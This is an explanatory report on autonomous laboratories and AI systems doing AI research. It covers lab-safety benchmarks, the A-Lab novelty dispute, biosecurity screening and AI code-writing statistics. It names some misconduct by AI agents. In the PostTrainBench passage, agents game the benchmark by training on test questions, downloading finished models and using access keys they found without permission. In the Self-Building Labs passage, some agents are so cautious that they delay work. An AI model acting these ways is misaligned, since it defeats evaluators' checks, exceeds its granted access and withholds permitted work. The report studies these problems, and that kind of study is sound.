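AutoDNA can plan new experiments, but people had to build and arrange its hardware. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that work an AI system could do. The paper's system receives a scientific goal, photographs of the room and a list of the equipment. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory that it keeps up to date, and to work out which skills the robots lack. It then practises the missing skills in the twin and, with a user's approval, on the real machines.

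In the main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, from cadmium and sulphur compounds. A person provided the initial information and approved the plan. The system wrote a program of 236 commands for the liquid-handling robot, tested it in a simulator and recorded a digital fingerprint of the reviewed file, so that the laboratory's gateway would reject the program if anyone changed it afterwards. A robot arm then sealed the 96-well plate and carried it to a reader, which kept it at 60 °C for eight hours. The brightest wells were among the most alkaline, at pH 10.

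The system did not design a second plate from these results, so the experiment is better evidence that it can set up a laboratory than that it can make discoveries in one. It also designed a missing vial holder, printed it in plastic, and used a robot arm to install it. On an existing chemistry platform, it predicted to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would reach the far end of the tubing, which took five to ten minutes. The more ambitious demonstrations, such as a mobile robot that takes samples between floors by elevator, took place only in simulation.

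The agents needed people most when they lacked physical information or could not settle a disagreement. On the chemistry platform, the cameras could not show how far a needle should descend into a vial, so an operator helped determine the depth. Some agents acted on assumptions they should have checked, while others were so cautious that they delayed the work. Agents that disagreed could continue disagreeing until someone intervened. Bai and colleagues found that agents work too fast for anyone to inspect everything they do, and concluded that the system should bring people the unresolved decisions and the conflicting evidence.

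### VERID, or who found the fault

Google's study, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), is useful because it records who found the cause of each problem. The researchers gave an agent access to a digital twin that tracks every pipette tip and the liquid in every well. The robots would carry out only those agent commands that had first worked in the twin. All the tests used dyes and water.

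The first task was to dilute a dye by half, eleven times in a row. The agent saw that each step was diluting it by much less than half, and suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were also at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and that some pressed against the floor and became partly blocked. The agent raised the tips and changed how it mixed, and the dilutions came out almost right.

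The agent diagnosed a later fault itself. It had planned to lower eight tips into a trough, but the simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent instead mixed the dye with seven tips, leaving the eighth dry. The eighth then gave readings 28% to 47% lower than the others, as if it were faulty. To check, the agent repeated the mixing with the first tip left dry, and this time the first tip gave the low reading. The dry tip was accurate both times, while mixing had coated the inside of the other seven with dye, which then washed into the wells and added about 41% to the intended amount.

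In the last test, agents had to identify unknown dye mixtures from camera images. Scores measured error, so lower was better. One agent got worse over four rounds, from 247 to 307, partly because it used dye so concentrated that it saturated the camera. It worked out the cause and left notes for the next agent, which scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. The notes may not explain the whole improvement, because a different agent with no notes had scored 85 on an earlier set. With so few runs, some of the difference may come from luck or easier mixtures.

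Google has also tested its agent on proteins. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a search for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. The system identified one molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognise myoglobin. The system then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Staff still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

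### Eve

Eve goes further than the other three in choosing what to study. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes how researchers combined the robot scientist with large language models and automated reasoning, then gave it extensive information about baker's yeast, including its genes, metabolism and earlier studies. Eve identified biological questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and used them to refine its knowledge. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says Eve can generate new scientific knowledge as well as analyse data.

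She and King nevertheless say such laboratories are meant to take over the more routine parts of forming hypotheses and designing experiments. People still set priorities, interpret the wider context and develop research programmes.

### What still slows physical work

A better AI model could reduce the number of rounds an experiment needs, but it could not make a slow reaction finish sooner. Ginkgo's plates usually incubated for 20 hours, and for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If all the plates in each round had incubated together, incubation for the six rounds would have taken about five days, but the study took six months. Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, but it included preparing lysate, buying reagents and sharing instruments with other users.

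Laboratories can save time by running experiments side by side. When AutoDNA merged similar procedures, it cut one set of experiments from about 24 hours to less than seven. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which searches for new materials, repeats its experimental cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In Toronto, however, the model's cycle of reasoning, writing code, moving the robot and looking at the result was sometimes too slow for the chemistry. Bai and colleagues therefore had the model turn successful movements into ordinary scripts, which run without it unless something unexpected happens.

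Automation also changes what laboratories spend money on. Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. Google's team tested its agents with food colouring partly to avoid wasting expensive biochemicals. Setting up the laboratory is expensive too, because instruments from different manufacturers have different programming interfaces. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, warns that without a common standard every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project. A system that builds its own robot skills might reduce that expense, but Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering work their system saves.

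Many instruments are also designed for human hands. To load a plate into a machine that separates the chemicals in a sample, one of the Toronto robots had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer without forcing it and place the plate with an error of less than a millimetre. Cameras alone were not accurate enough for such fine insertions, so the robot also needed to sense force and twisting. In the A-Lab's early days, its staff solved a similar problem more simply by attaching a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

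Faults are harder to handle when the equipment does not report them. Some of the Toronto devices failed without sending an error message, so the agent could not tell whether they had worked. A digital twin does not solve this by itself, because it may still show a plate in place after a robot has dropped it. When the equipment does report a problem, recovery can be quick. A communication failure interrupted Google's agent on the fourth of four dyes, and the agent resumed there because the twin had recorded the first three. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the whole process overnight. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem.

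## Accidents, false findings and misuse in autonomous laboratories

An autonomous laboratory can do harm in three ways, and each needs its own remedy. A robot may cause an accident, for example by heating a sealed vessel until it bursts. The laboratory may report making a compound that it did not make, even though no machine broke down. Or a customer may use a laboratory that works properly to make something dangerous. A temperature limit could keep the vessel from bursting, but it would not prevent the false report or the misuse.

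### How a wrong instruction becomes an accident

A language model can write a protocol that reads well and runs without a software error but injures someone. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Suppose a protocol tells a robot to add a whole bottle of reagent to a flask at once, when a chemist would add it drop by drop because the reaction gives off heat. The reagent is in stock and the volume is within the pump's range, so a format check approves the command. The heat speeds up the reaction, and the flask boils over. A chemist at the bench would probably feel the flask getting hot and stop, but the robot keeps pumping unless it has a temperature sensor and a rule for responding to the readings.

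Faulty equipment can also cause the mistake. If the thermometer is stuck at 20 °C, a model will keep heating even if it has the chemistry right.

### Can models recognise a hazard?

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice danger in a real laboratory. They photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, then built 164 tasks around the images. The tasks follow American workplace-safety rules and have four levels of risk. A robot may carry out a harmless task, must double-check a low-risk one, should stop and alert a person at moderate risk, and should refuse at high risk.

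Each model answered multiple-choice questions and took a more open test, in which it had to list hazards, explain what could go wrong and write a plan. The safety score averages the measures from the open test. The last column covers only moderate and high risks.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Serious risks rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1% |
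| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied on the multiple-choice test but were almost ten points apart on the open test, so a laboratory should not choose a model by its multiple-choice score. When models misjudged a serious risk, they nearly always underestimated it. GPT-5.2, which had the best safety score, underestimated serious risks about a third of the time.

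GPT-5.2's score of 53.7 is not the percentage of the time it behaves safely. Its plans scored 86.6 for feasibility, close to the human score of 88.4, but another model graded both, and it graded leniently. Only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched what experts would have done. It was much weaker at identifying hazards. Its lists of hazard patterns overlapped with the experts' lists by 24%, compared with 87% for people.

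Some of the problems arose because the models focused on solid, high-contrast objects and tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. Sharper images and the wrist cameras helped. Safety scores fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions.

GPT-5.2 also helped write the tasks, which may have favoured it. By the end of 2026, newer models had replaced all of those in the table, and they may well score higher. The benchmark covers only the written plan, so it doesn't measure what a robot would do next.

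### Acting on what actually happened

A robot that can identify every hazard in a laboratory can still cause an accident if it doesn't check that its last move worked. A centrifuge, for example, needs tubes of equal weight in opposite slots. Suppose a robot tries to put the first tube in slot 1 of 12 but puts it in slot 2 instead. The second tube must then go in slot 8. If the robot follows its original plan and uses slot 7, the centrifuge will be unbalanced when it spins.

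*Labference* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of adjustment. It includes the centrifuge task, but its first results come from a simpler task that uses a simulated balance. A robot sees the target weight and the current reading, and has to add one of four standard weights. If the target is 180 grams and the balance reads 130, the robot should add the 50-gram weight.

Two of the systems were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Each trained on 180 demonstrations and made 50 attempts. They chose the right weight in 20% and 18% of attempts, compared with 25% for picking at random, and completed the task in 16% and 8%. They were often better at moving weights than at working out which one was needed. In one run, the robot neatly delivered 100 grams when the balance needed only another 10.

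A controller based on a GPT model chose correctly in all ten of its attempts and completed eight. In the other two, weights slipped or fell. The controller needed about 30 minutes of computing for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused during that computing, but in a real laboratory an overheating flask would continue to heat up. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the setup differed from that of the other two systems.

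### Hard limits on equipment

Because models make such mistakes, *Safe-SDL* puts safety limits in separate software between the model and the machines. Engineers first define these limits, such as maximum temperatures, chemicals that must be kept apart and areas that a robot arm must not enter.

A control barrier function then keeps the equipment inside those limits while it is running. Let h be the remaining safety margin. The software allows only actions that satisfy

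dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If a reactor must stay below 80 °C, the margin is 80 minus the current temperature. With γ set at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, by 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the model asks for 1 °C a minute at 60 °C, the software passes the command on unchanged. If it asks for 5 °C, the software makes the smallest correction that is safe and allows 2 °C.

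The guarantee fails if the controls are too weak. For example, turning off the heater will not stop the temperature from rising if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The guarantee also depends on an accurate thermometer and on engineers having anticipated the hazard.

*Safe-SDL* adds a procedure borrowed from databases. The model submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms what happened. If a step fails, the software aborts the operation, rolls it back and records the failure. The software cannot undo a physical step such as mixing two chemicals, so the most important safeguards are the checks before that step and devices that do not depend on the software, such as a switch that cuts the power when a furnace gets too hot. King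 recommends physical and software fail-safes, and the ability to suspend the whole system immediately.

Letting the model check its own work is useful but does not replace these limits. AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system corrects some of its own errors but still needs an expert.

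### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known controversy about an autonomous laboratory involved no dangerous action by the robots, so none of these limits would have prevented it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets were stable or nearly stable according to calculations, and for 52 of them the team knew of no earlier report of synthesis.

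The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify the compound. Machine-learning models predicted which compounds each powder contained, and an automated fitting program checked the predictions. The lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target compound made up more than half of the product.

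Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns. They looked closely at 36 compounds classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one problem with 35 of them.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The predicted pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
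| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns whether two metals in a crystal are ordered, with each in its own positions, or disordered, with both occupying the same set of positions at random. The A-Lab's targets were often ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. To show that it had made a new compound in these cases, the A-Lab had to prove that the metals were ordered.

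Five of the products contained lead, antimony and one other metal. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the product containing tin, X-ray diffraction could hardly have distinguished an ordered structure from a disordered one, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they acknowledged that others might improve on their fits. But a poor reconstruction would not explain why known compounds were missing from the original analysis.

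Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already responded to an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In an *Author Correction* that *Nature* eventually published, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The success rate is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, down from 71%. The paper's title, now *An autonomous laboratory for the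 accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer includes the word "novel".

The correction settles the argument about novelty largely in the critics' favour, but the two sides still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues think it misidentified most of its products, while the original team stands by 36 of them. The corrected claim is close to what Li thinks a self-driving laboratory's results can support, which is that the laboratory made its targets according to stated criteria. Showing that the materials are new requires separate evidence.

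Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, says that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. He gives the example of a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that Microsoft's MatterGen predicted, which turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

### How a closed loop builds on its own error

A misread diffraction pattern may lead to one bad paper in an ordinary laboratory, but in a closed loop it also affects which experiments the laboratory runs next. The A-Lab, for example, stopped working on a target once its software reported a yield above 50%, so a false success would have ended the search for a recipe that worked.

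A wrong reading could also mislead later experiments if the laboratory relies on its past results. The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances, including what each pair formed. If a new recipe led to the same intermediate substances as an earlier one, the laboratory inferred the outcome and skipped the remaining tests. This could eliminate up to 80% of the possible experiments, but a false entry could also make the laboratory reject a good recipe without ever running the test that would have exposed the mistake.

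This is a weakness of the design, but neither the critics nor the correction links a particular error to it. It probably had a limited effect on the published results, since 35 of the original 41 successes came from recipes that software proposed from the literature before the loop began improving them.

Speed makes the problem worse even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 recipes, of which 20 work. Its software recognises 19 of the 20, but also reports success for 5% of the 980 failures, which is 49 recipes. Of the 68 reported successes, 72% are false.

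If a second laboratory repeats those 68 with an equally accurate but independent method, about 18 real successes and two false ones should remain. Running the same software on the same patterns would remove far fewer false successes, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. Another group should therefore make the compound again and, where possible, identify it with a different technique.

A laboratory can remove many errors before that stage. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring which elements the sample contains and checking whether known compounds could explain a pattern before announcing a new compound. Software could do much of this routinely. Replicating every result in full would be too expensive, so it makes sense to start with those that other experiments will rely on.

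### What remote laboratories change about misuse

Dangerous biology has always required skill as well as information. A person may read how to do an experiment and still fail because she contaminates her cells or cannot tell whether a step has worked. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. The need for it has given the public some protection from untrained people who want to cause harm.

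A remote laboratory can supply some of that skill as a service. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how Ginkgo, the company whose robots ran GPT-5's protein experiments, now lets scientists around the world submit an experiment, receive a price and have the work done remotely. Visitors to its Boston laboratory could request experiments in ordinary English. The service greatly helps scientists who lack a well-equipped laboratory. It could also let a malicious customer run experiments without bench skills, and that customer could ask an AI model to help with the design.

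The best evidence on how much AI helps novices comes from hands-on studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were much shorter.

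AI made no clear difference to whether participants completed the three core tasks. With AI, 5.2% did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% without it (5 of 76). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

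Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. One reason may be that the difficulty lay in practical skills, such as handling a pipette or recognising healthy cells. But the models also failed at planning, frequently suggesting the wrong genetic sequences and reagents.

These results are reassuring about a novice working alone with a mid-2025 model, but much less so about remote laboratories, where robots would do the manual work that held many participants back. A robot would still carry out a bad design, so the customer would need a model that makes fewer mistakes than the models in the trial did. Models have improved a great deal since then. A more relevant trial would give novices a current model and access to a remote laboratory, with harmless tasks and close supervision.

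### Screening customers and DNA orders

Equipment limits do little to prevent misuse, because a dangerous experiment may be safe for the robots. The laboratory has to know who its customers are and what they are trying to make.

A laboratory can start screening a customer by confirming that the person works for a real institution, that the institution knows about the project, and that any necessary safety approvals exist. It should make these checks even if an AI agent places the order, because a legitimate customer's agent might request something the customer never intended. A named person should be responsible for each sensitive order.

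DNA screening is a check on the material ordered. Before making a piece of DNA, a supplier can compare its sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and ask an expert to review any match. A match doesn't prove bad intentions, since a vaccine researcher may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The two kinds of screening therefore work best together.

A customer could try to avoid both by dividing the work. In the position paper *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (also known as *Risks of AI Scientists*), Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) warn that someone may ask an agent for several harmless components that together serve a harmful purpose. A remote laboratory is better placed than a DNA supplier to notice this, because it sees the planned experiment as well as the sequence. It would need to review a customer's orders together, and would still miss any sent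 to another company.

Laboratories that make their own DNA create another gap in screening. AutoDNA, the Shanghai system, has already improved a method of building DNA one letter at a time. A laboratory that can do this doesn't have to order from a supplier, so nobody screens the sequence unless the laboratory does. Screening should therefore take place wherever a machine makes DNA.

### Safeguards before autonomy

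Tang and colleagues argue that developers should prioritise safeguards over making scientific agents more powerful. They recommend training and licences for users, regular audits of usage logs, and oversight of the tools that agents use. They also want agents to understand risk better and to learn from the effects of their actions on their surroundings. The strongest reason they give is that a planning mistake can have physical consequences before anyone has read the plan.

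Others see automation itself as a safety measure. *Labference* notes that it can reduce people's exposure to hazardous work, and an acid splash that would injure a chemist would only damage a robot arm. Robots also don't skip steps because they are tired. Automated laboratories can keep better records, too. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's results compound by compound because the team had published its diffraction patterns, including those that fitted badly. Critics would have had much less to examine if a chemist had tried 58 recipes by hand and written up only the best three.

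The case for automation is convincing for routine injuries, but it depends on how many experiments the laboratory runs. If a robot has one-tenth as many accidents per experiment but does a hundred times as many experiments, total accidents rise tenfold. Fewer people would be in the room, but a fire or an escaped pathogen could spread beyond it. Good records help investigators after an accident but don't prevent one, and they contain only what the sensors measured.

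The safeguards a laboratory needs before it starts experiments depend on the harm a failure could do. King proposes proportionate oversight, based on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and what equipment the system controls. He would increase autonomy only after a system has proved reliable. Google's agents could learn to pipette by making mistakes with dye and water, wasting some plastic tips. A laboratory that handles pathogens can't learn containment that way, so its safeguards have to work before the first experiment.

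## AI systems doing AI research

AI research needs no robots, and its experiments often run much faster than those in a physical laboratory. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI and ran many of the experiments, but people still made most of the decisions about which questions to pursue.

### Writing the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more that includes scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts his company's share at about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

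A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster work. If an engineer takes as long to explain a task to an agent as she would to write the code herself, the AI share goes from zero to 100% but she gets no more done. Anthropic therefore also measures output per person. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Most of the code seems to work. Anthropic had Claude judge whether coding sessions succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude judged 76% of sessions successful in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This measure misses bugs that appear after the session, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Anthropic's staff don't all agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in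 late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

### Experiments with a fixed target

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

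The comparison between models is fair because the test stays the same. But the figure of 52 is weak evidence about real training runs. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have already spent years speeding up the code behind frontier models. The person might also have got well past 4 with another week.

Agents do less well when the problems are more varied. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark with 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to making finished models run more efficiently. An agent gets working code and up to 12 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. It can check its progress any number of times, but a hidden test determines the final score.

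The score is the share of the gap between the starting result and the best conceivable one that the agent closes. On one task, the starting program solves 11% of problems. An agent that reaches 74% has gained 63 of the 89 available points, so it scores 71%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score across all the tasks, at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pre-training tasks.

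These scores are hard to interpret because the best conceivable result may be impossible. For example, no model can predict every word of a text it has never seen, so an agent could do excellent work on pre-training and still score low. Scores for human researchers under the same time limit would provide a useful comparison. The agents still had clear weaknesses. They stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and tried to take shortcuts. But agents are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two and a half months before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

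PostTrainBench, published in March 2026, tests how well AI agents do post-training, one stage of making a model. An agent receives a small pre-trained model and has ten hours on a single H100 GPU to post-train it for a particular test. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The developers had far more resources, but they were building general assistants. An agent could concentrate on one test, which sometimes gave it an advantage. On a test of whether a model can call other software correctly, an agent got Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

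Some agents cheated on PostTrainBench by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A company that gives agents a score to maximise has to check how they reached it, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, attempts a whole machine-learning project. It proposes an idea, searches the literature to see whether the idea is new, writes and runs the experiments, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. *Nature* published the work in March 2026.

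The best-known test took place a year earlier. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar concepts in new ways had not worked well.

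The result is impressive for a system that did every step, but the standard was modest. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. People had also chosen the three from a larger batch, a task that takes judgement.

### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people, which people may one day have to do. To study this now, researchers use a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the task rather than copy the weak model's errors.

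Researchers measure success by how much of a performance gap a method recovers:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) / (strong model's best result − weak model's result)

The strong model's best result is its score after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model's best result is 80%. A training method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

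Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23%, while the agents recovered 97%. In the example, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method to 79.4%. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing what they found. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

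If the two researchers worked ordinary hours, they spent about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. Given ten weeks, they might have closed much of the gap, but a company may care more that the agents can work in parallel. At these prices, a company can afford to try many ideas that a researcher would never get to.

A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible explanation is that methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. Another is that a long search against one score can find methods that suit that test better than they suit the underlying problem.

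The study was also possible only because its designers knew the correct answers, which they needed to calculate the strong model's best result and so tell the agents how well they were doing. When people have to supervise a system more capable than they are, they won't have the answers. An agent can run 800 hours of experiments on a stand-in for that situation, but someone still has to decide whether the stand-in resembles it closely enough.

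### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could make the smaller, everyday decisions in research. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

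The best model from November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66). Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so in 64% (about 83).

Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments at which the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so a different suggestion had a good chance of being better. The result therefore does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

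A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours. A model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest has the better idea in

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of all cases. This comes to more than half only if d is above 68%, and few researchers go wrong that often. The calculation assumes that the selected moments are typical of good and bad decisions, which they may not be.

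The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. The judge may be biased toward the way Claude models write, but this would presumably affect both scores. Anthropic calls the result an early signal, which seems right given that the difference is 17 wins.

Anthropic acknowledges that its staff are still much better than Claude at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But the company argues that Claude can speed up research without this judgment, because each person can direct much more work if they spend their time choosing directions and Claude does everything else.

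### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each day that people work, but OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran. Its workday is eight hours, so one agent running around the clock adds three agent-workdays a day, even if it spends hours on an idea that doesn't work. The figure is equivalent to roughly one agent running continuously for each researcher.

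Researchers' use of AI agents varies widely. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

OpenAI sorted the agents' work into the categories that Epoch AI had proposed for AI research. Every category grew between January and August. 龙 (2026), in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, gives the increases in text and code that agents wrote per researcher per day, measured in tokens, which are short fragments of text:

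| Type of work | Increase in tokens per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 198,200 |
| Technical help and review | 158,800 |
| Launching, monitoring and debugging runs | 133,100 |

High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total, partly because plans are short. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

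Agents have changed how researchers get help. Fewer people now post in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours where several teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, and researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents.

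Agents still need help with longer jobs. Over the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). A team might let agents watch its training runs overnight but still have engineers write the software that serves the model to customers.

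### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated in July 2026 what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research as a whole. His simplest model is a standard one from economics:

U = M^β

Kwa puts the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI at one half. With that share, an eightfold increase in code would multiply a researcher's total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code and that each new line is worth as much as an old one.

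The model also assumes that extra code can partly make up for other work. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa checked what happens if σ is lower or higher than the model assumes.

| σ | Coding speed-up | Time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

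In the top row, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding 23 times as fast. In the bottom row, extra code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding and a smaller speed-up is enough. The overall gain hardly changes between the two rows.

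The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' code was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, though the true figure could plausibly have been from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long, the eightfold increase becomes a 4.4-fold increase, and the simple model gives a gain of about 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because output kept rising after AI was writing most of the code.

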